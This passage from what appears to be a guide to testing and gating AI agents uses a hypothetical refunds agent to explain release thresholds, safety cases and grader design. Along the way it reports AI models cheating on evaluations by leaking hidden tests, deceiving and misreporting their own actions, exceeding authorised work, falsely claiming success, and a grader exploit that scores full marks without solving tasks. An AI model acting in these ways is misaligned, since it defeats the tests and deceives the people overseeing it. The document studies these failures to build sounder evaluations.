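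Requiring higher reliability also shortens the tasks that an agent can take on. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but about 3 hours for 80%. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

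A simple model shows how quickly the horizon can shrink. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, and h is its horizon at 50%, the longest task it completes with probability S is

t = h × ln(S) / ln(0.5)

If an agent succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks (h = 16 hours), the model predicts 80% success on tasks of about 5 hours, 99% on tasks of 14 minutes and 99.9% on tasks of 83 seconds. METR's figure for 80% success is lower than predicted, at 3 hours. These numbers don't carry over to refunds, because METR mainly tests software work and the model assumes a constant risk of failure, which is rarely the case. But they are a reason for the shop to assign single refunds instead of asking the agent to clear a week's backlog, and to measure success at the reliability it needs.

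### Gates

The requirements describe the agent the shop wants in full use. A gate applies them to one move between stages. It specifies the thresholds, the evidence required and the person who decides. For wrong refunds, the shop uses a failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level.

| To enter | Requests completed | Failure bound for wrong refunds | Who decides |
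|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 80% of sandbox tasks | 1 in 100 | Head of the agent team |
| Human approval of each action | 90% of real requests, without effect | 1 in 100 | Head of customer service |
| Release to 1% of requests | 90% under human approval | 1 in 1,000 | Head of customer service, with a veto for the privacy officer |
| Full use | 90% of live requests | 1 in 1,000 | Management, with the same veto |

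To pass each gate, the agent must also have disclosed no customer's data in the previous stage. It must meet a stricter pass mark for refunds to enter the stage without reviewers.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that an agent meet minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before it leaves a sandboxed pilot. They warn that developers can optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that an organisation could use good scores to justify a premature release. They therefore treat the thresholds as necessary but not sufficient.

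The people who built the agent shouldn't be the only ones who decide on its release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Tuan and Sanyal also allow conditional approval. The shop might, for example, release the agent only for orders under 50 dollars. It should define that option beforehand, or it will become the usual way around a failed test.

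The shop sets all this before it sees results because people can otherwise find reasons to accept almost any score. Suppose the agent's true completion rate is 88%. In a test of 200 independent trials, it has a better than one in five chance of scoring at least 90%. If the team can repeat the test up to five times and keep the best result, the chance of passing rises to around 70%. A team can also raise its chance of passing by deciding afterwards that some failed tasks were unfair. Before testing, the shop should write down the agent's version, the tasks, the graders, the number of trials and the rule for discarding a broken trial. If a task turns out to be faulty, the team can correct it and run the whole test again.

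AI developers have adopted parts of this practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that their policies set conditions for halting development or deployment and specify when and how often evaluations take place.

Gates also need conditions for returning an agent to an earlier stage. For the refunds agent, one disclosure sends it back to the sandbox. During the 1% release, three wrong refunds in a day send it back to human approval. With 200 requests a day and a true error rate of exactly 1 wrong refund in 1,000 requests, chance alone would trigger this second rule about once in two and a half years. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had not captured, and paused access. It used those failures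 to build new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Blocked attempts should count as well. If the agent tries to pay 500 dollars and the payment tool refuses, the shop loses nothing, but it learns something about the agent's judgement. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wants AI companies to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it.

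### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in September 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of its own actions. It also tended to go beyond the work it had permission to do, without checking back.

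The model had improved in other respects. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to choose between persistence and staying within authorised limits. Averaging all the test results could have hidden the failures in honesty and authorisation behind this improvement. OpenAI instead based its decision to pause the release on those failures.

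Neither report gives a score or a threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set its standard in advance or judged the results as they came in. The shop would need the numbers in writing, because a manager under pressure to launch could easily reinterpret an unwritten standard.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The article gives no results for the model on honesty or authorisation. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages (research, use by employees and release to the public) and said that a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next.

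### The assurance case

A gate shows whether the agent met numerical thresholds, but someone still has to explain why meeting them justifies the next step. They do this in an assurance case, the kind of written argument that AMLAS helps developers build. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, a standard that allows some risk.

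For the refunds agent, the main claim might be that this version is safe enough to handle 1% of refund requests without prior approval. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It completes at least 90% of requests | Results under human approval | The test period contained no holiday rush |
| It pays fewer than 1 wrong refund in 1,000 | The failure bound from the same stage | Reviewers approved wrong refunds without noticing |
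| It doesn't disclose other customers' data | A check of the lookup tool's code, attempted attacks in the sandbox, and no disclosures so far | Staff notes on an order contain another customer's details |
| Any remaining damage from refunds is limited | Proof of the limits in the payment tool, and a test of the off switch | The agent can pay by another route |

The last claim gives a worst case of 20,000 dollars a day, or 200 refunds of 100 dollars. The shop also has to explain in the argument why the earlier results apply to the release. The agent and the kind of customer stay the same and only the reviewer is removed, so the shop must use the agent's original proposals as evidence, not the results after reviewers corrected them.

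AI developers are starting to apply the idea to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. The guidelines' recommendations include tamper-proof transcripts and thresholds that block a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested.

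The main criticism of safety cases is that people can write them to justify a decision they have already made. A team that wants to launch looks for supporting evidence, and a long document can conceal how weak that evidence is. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger.

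Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and focused on risks. Without one, managers make the same decision on assumptions that nobody has written down, and critics have nothing specific to challenge. The shop can reduce the bias by setting the gate's conditions first and asking someone outside the team to argue that the agent isn't ready. Mowshowitz lists similar measures in OpenAI's guidelines: recorded dissent, a search for reasons why the run might go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He considers the guidelines a large improvement, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

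## Building the test tasks and the graders

The shop's gates depend on numbers such as "90% of requests completed", which are reliable only if the tasks and graders are sound. A good agent can fail a gate because a task is unfair, or a bad one can pass because a grader is lax, and neither error can be detected from the score alone.

### Writing the tasks

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, instead of waiting until they have hundreds. Early changes to an agent usually have effects large enough to show up in a small set of tasks, although the gates need many more trials. Teams can take tasks from the checks developers already do by hand, the bug tracker and the support queue. The refunds agent has no live failures yet, so the shop uses customer complaints, mistakes its staff have made with refunds, and errors from the agent's first tryouts.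 The shop replaces the customers' names and addresses.

Each task should be clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The shop can check this by giving two experienced employees the same task and transcripts. Suppose the customer reports a cracked kettle "a while after delivery" and the policy allows claims for 30 days. One employee would pay and the other would refuse, so the task needs a date. The agent must also be able to find out every requirement the grader checks. Anthropic describes a fault like this in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a good agent can fail.

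Next, someone writes a reference solution, a known correct way to complete the task, and runs the graders on it. For the kettle, this is a recorded series of tool calls that finds the order, confirms the customer's identity and pays 40 dollars. If the graders accept it, the task is solvable and at least one correct result passes. For *FDE-Bench*, a benchmark in which agents set up software on servers, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) also wrote a second solution for each task, because a grader may accept only the approach its author had in mind. When a capable agent fails all of many trials on a task, Anthropic suspects a fault in the task before it suspects the agent.

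The set also needs cases where the agent should hold back. Anthropic learned this from web search. If every test question requires a search, an agent that searches for everything gets full marks. Of the shop's first 40 tasks, 24 call for a refund, 12 for a refusal and 4 for a handover to staff. In some of the 24, the agent must ask a question before it issues the refund, for example when the order contains two kettles. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. When a request could refer to more than one thing, the models changed something without asking in 38.8% of runs, despite instructions to ask.

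When the agent should refuse a refund, a grader that checks only that the database contains no refund will pass an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks of tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In one of those tasks, the agent should look up a ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse. With this kind of grader, an idle agent would pass 12 of the shop's 40 tasks. The grader for a refusal should therefore also check that the agent looked up the order, recorded the right reason and told the customer.

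Every trial starts from a fresh copy of the database, without files or memory from earlier trials. If a refund from the previous trial is still in the database, a correct agent will refuse to pay it again and the grader will mark the agent wrong. Leftover data can also raise a score. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials.

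### New abilities and regression

Tasks that test a new ability should be hard for the agent, so that engineers have something to improve. For example, the shop might write ten tasks about orders where one discount covered several items, and the agent might solve two. A regression suite, by contrast, should have a pass rate close to 100%. Once the agent handles the discount tasks reliably, the shop moves them into the regression suite and writes harder ones.

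A single failure in the suite does not prove a regression. If the agent succeeds 98% of the time on each of 40 tasks, more than half of all runs will include at least one failure, so the shop repeats a failed task before blaming the latest change.

A suite that the agent always passes cannot show improvement either. According to Anthropic, the code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests missed the model's gains on longer and more complex tasks. Engineers can also adjust the agent's instructions until it passes the 40 tasks they know, without making it better at anything else. For the gates, the shop keeps a separate set of tasks that these engineers never see.

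### Code, models and people as graders

| Grader | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Wrong amounts, wrong orders, missing identity checks, unwanted changes | Rude or misleading replies; it may also reject a correct result in an unexpected form | Time to write; almost nothing to run |
| Language model | Misleading explanations, poor tone, decisions the evidence doesn't support | Whatever its instructions leave vague; its verdicts can vary between runs | One or more model calls per trial, plus human verdicts to check it against |
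| Human expert | Bad judgement, and faults that nobody thought to list | Details overlooked through fatigue; reviewers may also disagree | Minutes of skilled work per trial |

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, with models where grading needs more flexibility, and with people sparingly, mainly to check the other graders. If an employee needs five minutes to read each transcript, reviewing 10,000 trials takes 833 hours.

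People should still read some transcripts at every stage, because graders detect only the faults that someone anticipated. A model can help review them. An automated analysis of transcripts in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found an airline agent that refunded 200 dollars for a delayed flight when its instructions set the amount at 100 dollars.

### The graders for one refund

For the cracked kettle, the shop writes these checks:

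```
Start:  order 1041, one kettle, 40 dollars, delivered yesterday,
        bought by customer 77; no earlier refund

The trial passes only if every check passes.

Code
1  refunds        exactly one new entry: order 1041, customer 77, 40.00
2  payments       exactly one new payment: customer 77's card, 40.00
3  identity log   customer 77 confirmed before the refund
4  other records  no changes, except notes on order 1041
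5  outbox         one email to customer 77, stating the amount as 40

Language model, one separate question per call
6  "Did the agent tell the customer anything false?"              no
7  "Did it discuss the order before it confirmed her identity?"   no
```

The code checks don't use the agent's closing message, because it may not match the outcome. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that writes graders, gives priority to the database whenever it can settle the point. It describes a grader that accepted a run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation, although no identity check was on record.

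Anthropic's example refund task requires a refund of at most 100 dollars. That tests the cap, but a 60-dollar refund for a 40-dollar kettle would pass, so the shop's checks specify the exact amount. The agent must complete the identity check but can otherwise choose its own steps.

Check 4 tests for changes nobody asked for. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also changed something without authorisation, for example by cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. The figure was 4.1% without the ambiguous requests, where the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met. The rate for refunds may be quite different, but a grader that checked only for the right refund would miss every such case.

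Although only a complete pass counts at a gate, developers can also record partial success, since an agent that finds the order and confirms the customer's identity but fails to pay is closer to working than one that gives up at once.

Before using the checks on an agent, the shop tries them on runs whose correct verdict it already knows:

| Test run | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass |
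| The reference solution, plus an extra look at the refund policy | Pass |
| The reference solution, with a differently worded email | Pass |
| No action at all | Fail |
| A refund of 39 dollars | Fail |
| The right refund without an identity check | Fail |
| A promise of a refund, but no payment | Fail |

Zhang and colleagues build most of their test runs mechanically. They remove a step or slightly change a value to get a near miss, which the grader must reject, and add something harmless to get a variant, which it must accept. They also delete one check from the grader to see whether any run now gets the wrong verdict. If the shop deletes check 3, the identity check, and all seven verdicts stay correct, none of the runs tests that check. Finally, they repeat everything three times and require the same verdicts each time.

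This method was applied to 146 airline and banking tasks from tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The graders gave the right verdicts on 89 tasks. On 33 others, they accepted at least one near miss and caught only 53% of near misses on average. On 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing would get full marks. No grader rejected a harmless variant, so every error found favoured the agent.

### Checking a model grader against people

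Code can compare 40 dollars with 39, but it can't determine whether a careful employee would have believed a customer's story. In the sandbox, the task's author can decide the answer in advance. Real requests have no answer decided beforehand, and the shop receives too many for staff to judge them all, so it uses a language model as the grader.

Anthropic suggests writing clear criteria, using a separate grader for each one, and letting the grader answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. These measures should reduce the grader's errors, but the shop still has to measure how many remain. Two employees judge 300 transcripts without seeing the grader's verdicts, then settle their disagreements. If only 1% of trials fail, a random 300 would contain about three failures, so the shop includes enough known failures to make the set 100 failures and 200 successes. It doesn't use these transcripts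 to adjust the grader's instructions, because the measured accuracy would then be higher than the grader's true accuracy.

Suppose the grader flags 90 of the 100 failures and 6 of the 200 successes, or 90% and 3%. The shop then runs it on 10,000 new trials, of which 1% are real failures:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real successes | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
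| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

Of the 387 flags, 297 (77%) are false. The grader wrongly flags only 3% of successes, but there are 99 times as many successes as failures.

Simple agreement hides this problem. The grader gives the correct verdict in 96.9% of trials, yet a grader that passed everything would be correct in 99%. Cohen's kappa, the measure Zhang and colleagues use, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

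κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ = gh + (1 − g)(1 − h) is the chance agreement, where g is the share of trials the grader passes and h is the share people pass. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The shop's grader scores 0.36, and a grader that passes everything scores 0.

The shop can also correct the failure rate for the grader's known errors. If the grader flags a share q of all trials, a share s of failures and a share f of successes, the estimated true failure rate is

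r = (q − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, r = (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 1%. But the estimate would be 1.6% if the grader had wrongly flagged five of the 200 successes instead of six, and 0.4% if it had wrongly flagged seven. The shop therefore can't use this grader alone to show that wrong refunds stay below 1 in 1,000.

The shop can still use the grader as a filter. Staff can read the 387 flagged transcripts in 32 hours and sort the real failures from the false alarms. That still leaves the ten failures the grader missed, or 1 in 1,000 trials, which alone would use up the shop's whole allowance for wrong refunds. Staff also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate how many failures the grader misses.

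Using several models as graders helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment in *Taxi* (2026), agents built on four models sorted 2,737 warnings from static analysis tools into real faults and false alarms. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, while about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. One code repository accounted for about half of these shared errors. Without it, all four were still wrong on 309 warnings, compared with an expected 65.

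### What faulty tests have done to results

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results varied too much by chance to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after repairs, but Anthropic had also switched to a less restrictive harness, so the faulty tests may not account for the whole difference. Agents can also appear to succeed on this benchmark without doing the work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes one that ran into errors and wrote invented values into a file.

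Some faults penalise agents that follow instructions. METR found tasks in its time horizon tests whose instructions gave a target score lower than the one the grader required. According to Anthropic, models such as Claude that aimed for the stated score did worse than models that ignored it.

In tau-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions, a finding that Rabanser and colleagues credit to *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set also mentions requests that the agent couldn't carry out because the dates were in the past. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents. The agents' stated confidence also matched their success rates better, because an agent that reports high confidence in a correct answer looks overconfident if the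 answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because a wrong answer key can fail the same good solution every time.

Faulty tasks can even change which agent looks better. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) compared several ways of running GPT-4o on these airline tasks. On the full set, a method in which the agent reviews its own work scored 44.8% and plain function calling scored 42.4%. Without the tasks that the paper judged to have wrong answer keys, function calling led by 55.3% to 51.7%. Chance may explain part of the reversal because there were so few tasks.

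SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. An agent passes a task if its change to the code satisfies tests it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details the description left open, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features the description didn't mention. OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but these 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of it.

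The audit also found that models' training data had included some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. The faults that made the tests reject correct solutions therefore also gave an advantage to models that had memorised the answers. A company with its own test tasks should keep them out of public code and documents.

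OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, a score of 80.3% must include passes on some broken tasks. One possible reason is that some tests accept incomplete work.

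AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks in an automatically selected list, and experienced engineers identified 249 in the same list. The two groups differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. Unsolvable tasks are a narrower category than broken ones, because a task with lax tests can still be solved.

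### Deciding how to score cheating

Even with a sound task, testers can disagree about what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

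| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. Scoring those attempts as failures could underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

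How a shop counts trials in which the agent found the answer can decide whether the agent passes a gate. Suppose the refunds agent passes 90 of 100 sandbox trials, but in 15 of those 90 it found the expected decision in a leftover test file. Its completion rate is 90% if the shop counts these trials as successes, 88% if it leaves them out and 75% if it counts them as failures. The gate for shadow running requires 80%. The shop should count them as failures, because live requests won't come with an answer file and the agent hasn't shown that it can make these decisions without one.

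Some shortcuts are legitimate, so a task has to state which ones the agent may take. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An engineer at work might be free to look there. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in tau²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The shop might not want its agent to find loopholes in the refund policy, even if customers would be pleased.

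Before the first scored trial, the shop decides which information and shortcuts the agent may use and lists them in the agent's instructions. If the agent cheats, the trial counts as a failure, and the shop reports the number of these trials separately. When the model grader answers "Unknown", a person decides. The shop counts a trial that runs out of time as a failure, but repeats one that stops because the test database crashed.

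The graders must also run where the agent can't reach them. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The official graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent could modify, and relied on the output. FDE-Bench avoids this by collecting only the files the agent submits and rebuilding the system from them in a fresh environment. The shop can do something similar by copying the database when a trial ends and running its checks on the copy.

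## Testing plans, reasoning and single actions

If the refunds agent completes 88% of its tasks, its developers know that it has to improve, but the score doesn't show them what to change. The agent may plan badly, mistype order numbers, overlook error messages or stop too early, and each fault needs a different repair. Ge and colleagues describe this problem at Anthropic, whose Claude Research system sends several agents to search for information at once. Users complained that the system missed facts that were easy to find. The team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools until it began tracing live runs.

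A good overall result can hide faults too. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) reports on work with MontyCloud, a company that automates cloud server management. Agents in its live environment completed their tasks but departed from company policies and skipped checks, and the existing tests did not detect this.

### One failed refund, step by step

A customer bought a kettle for 40 dollars and a toaster for 55 dollars in one order, number 1187. She writes that the kettle arrived cracked. This is the agent's trial:

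| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to confirm her identity, look up the order, refund the kettle, check the payment and tell her | Nothing yet | Valid plan |
| 2 | Checks her identity | Confirmed | Right |
| 3 | Looks up order 1178 | No such order for this customer | Wrong order number |
| 4 | Looks up order 1187 | Kettle 40, toaster 55, delivered yesterday | Right, and repairs step 3 |
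| 5 | Writes "I'll refund the kettle" and requests a payment of 95 dollars | The payment service times out without paying | Wrong amount |
| 6 | Tells her that the money is on its way, and stops | Nothing | False statement; stops too early |

The outcome grader finds no refund in the database and fails the trial. An engineer who sees only that result and the timeout in the log would probably make the payment service more reliable. In the next trial, the agent would then refund 95 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle, and the 100-dollar cap would not stop it.

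Four separate questions locate the faults:

| Question | Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the plan valid? | Check whether its steps would reach the goal with the available tools | Share of trials with a valid plan | Valid |
| Was each tool call right? | Compare the tool and its inputs with what the step needed | Shares of calls with the right tool and with the right inputs | Right tool in 4 of 4, right inputs in 2 of 4 |
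| Did the agent notice and repair its errors? | For each wrong call, look for a later step that corrects it | Share of errors repaired, and the steps this took | 1 of 2, after one step |
| Did it stop at the right point? | Compare the database with the goal when the agent stops | Shares of trials that end too early and too late | Too early |

A grader has to judge the plan without looking at what happened next, or it will mark down a sound plan because the trial failed. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs a model grader to check whether the tools could carry out the steps, and to ignore the final answer. It also separates the choice of tool from how the agent fills in the call. In step 5 the agent chose the right tool but gave it the wrong amount, so a better description of the tools in the harness would probably not help.

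Some unnecessary calls are harmless. An agent that reads the order twice, for example, only wastes a second. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) therefore labels each step helpful, neutral or harmful, so that agents don't lose marks for exploring.

For recovery, *SciAgentGym* (2026) uses the chance that the agent acts correctly immediately after a mistake. *LiveClawBench* (2026) has a measure that code can compute from the transcript alone:

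recovery quality = (retries with changed inputs + switches to another tool) / errors

An agent gets no credit for repeating the same call unchanged or for giving up. But this measure depends on error messages. If the payment in step 5 had gone through, there would have been no error message, and the measure would have missed the most expensive mistake in the trial. *LiveClawBench* also measures how often an agent checks a change within its next three steps. The refunds agent attempted one change, the payment, and never checked it.

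Better error messages may help agents recover. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), agents were given faulty tools. When the testers gave an agent a short description of what was wrong with its tools, it succeeded in most of the cases where it had failed. This suggests that the agents could often have worked around a fault if they had diagnosed it. Akshathala and colleagues recommend messages that state the cause, such as a missing permission, instead of "Operation Failed". The shop's payment tool could report that the payment's status is unknown and that the agent should check it before doing anything else.

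The last thing to test is whether the agent stops at the right time. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts it as a fault if the agent stops before it has met the goal or carries on after giving its final answer, and a grader can check for both. How an agent stops depends on the harness. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which surveys 17 agent frameworks, notes that OpenAI's development kit treats a text reply of the expected type, with no tool call, as the final output. Under that rule, the message in step 6 ends the run whether or not the shop has paid. Many harnesses also limit the number of turns. This stops a runaway agent, but reaching the limit is no evidence that the agent finished the work.

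Agents are often wrong about having finished. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents install research software, the agent ended the run in 102 of 181 failures, and in 60 of those it reported success. Many had run a real check first, but on the wrong target or with a weaker test than the benchmark's own. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) therefore has the agent propose to stop and point to its evidence. Ordinary code then decides whether it may stop by comparing that evidence with the record of tool outputs. The shop could let its agent close a case as refunded only when the payment log contains the right amount for the right item.

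### Why long tasks fail more often than their steps

If every step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, an agent completes n steps with probability

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 82% of 20-step tasks, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 36%. To complete 90% of these tasks, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. The formula shows why an agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail often, but real agents violate both of its assumptions.

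Agents repair some of their errors, so the formula underestimates their success rate. If an agent gets 95% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes in time, only 2.5% of steps leave a lasting error, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%.

The formula can also overestimate success, because later steps may be harder than earlier ones. Suppose a team measures 99% reliability per step on ten-step tasks and predicts that the agent will complete 82% of twenty-step tasks. If reliability falls to 93% per step over the last ten steps, because the conversation has grown long and contains earlier mistakes, the agent will complete only 44%.

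Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how strongly errors cluster. They studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science, and had labels for every step in the first two areas:

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

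When errors cluster, the same average error rate per step can go with quite different success rates, an effect the simple formula misses. If a is the programming error rate after a correct step and b is the rate after a wrong one, the long-run share of wrong steps is a / (a + 1 − b), or 4.8%. If errors at that rate were independent, 37% of 20-step runs would have no mistakes. With the measured clustering, 0.97²⁰ or 54% of runs have none, but the rest contain more mistakes each. A team therefore has to measure success on whole tasks of the length it intends to use.

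The jump in errors after a wrong step doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult task produces errors throughout. There is some evidence of a causal link, however. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) manually analyzes failures and estimates how many resemble cases where earlier errors in the conversation lead the model into new ones. Its estimates are about 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 33% and 48% on two other benchmarks, although it notes that judging single steps on such tasks is subjective. The number of actions agents can take before they break down also varies. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents that control a body in a physical or simulated world may fail abruptly after a few actions, while web agents can still handle the same number.

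How often agents recover depends on what counts as recovery. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent still solves the task, which happened in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake. In 38.5%, the agent never noticed the mistake. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether the agent corrected the particular error. Agents corrected 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Agents that corrected all their errors completed 60.0% of tasks, compared with 20.6% for those that corrected none. Correcting only some was no better, at 18.0%.

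Those runs used older models, and recovery seems to be improving. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Feedback from the environment matters as much as the agent's own ability to notice mistakes. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, programming agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test exposed the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. A refunds agent is at a disadvantage because paying 95 dollars instead of 40 triggers no error unless the shop builds a check for it.

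Engineers who only count errors can easily fix the wrong thing. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated calls, made up 45.1% of the mistakes, but only about a third of them were new, and the rest followed from earlier mistakes. Among reasoning mistakes, 69% were new. In the failed refund, repeated lookups of a wrong order would produce many bad calls with one cause. Developers should therefore look for the first mistake, although about 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

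Finding the first mistake in a run is laborious. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to do it by reading transcripts, and the best succeeded in 26.8% of the programming runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A much smaller model that they trained on human labels did better.

### Checking a plan before the agent carries it out

Testing finished steps finds faults after they have happened, but checking the plan first lets the shop find some of them before any money moves. A symbolic validator starts from the known facts and works through the plan one action at a time. It checks each action's preconditions and, if they hold, updates the facts with the action's effects. At the end it checks whether the goal is met. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because the validator follows a single path and doesn't have to search.

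After step 4, the agent knows the prices, so the harness can submit the remaining plan:

```
Known facts:  identity_confirmed(82)
              damaged(kettle)
              not refunded(kettle)
              price(kettle) = 40

Next action:  refund(82, kettle, 95)

Identity confirmed?       yes
Damaged?                  yes
Not yet refunded?         yes
Amount = price(kettle)?   no
```

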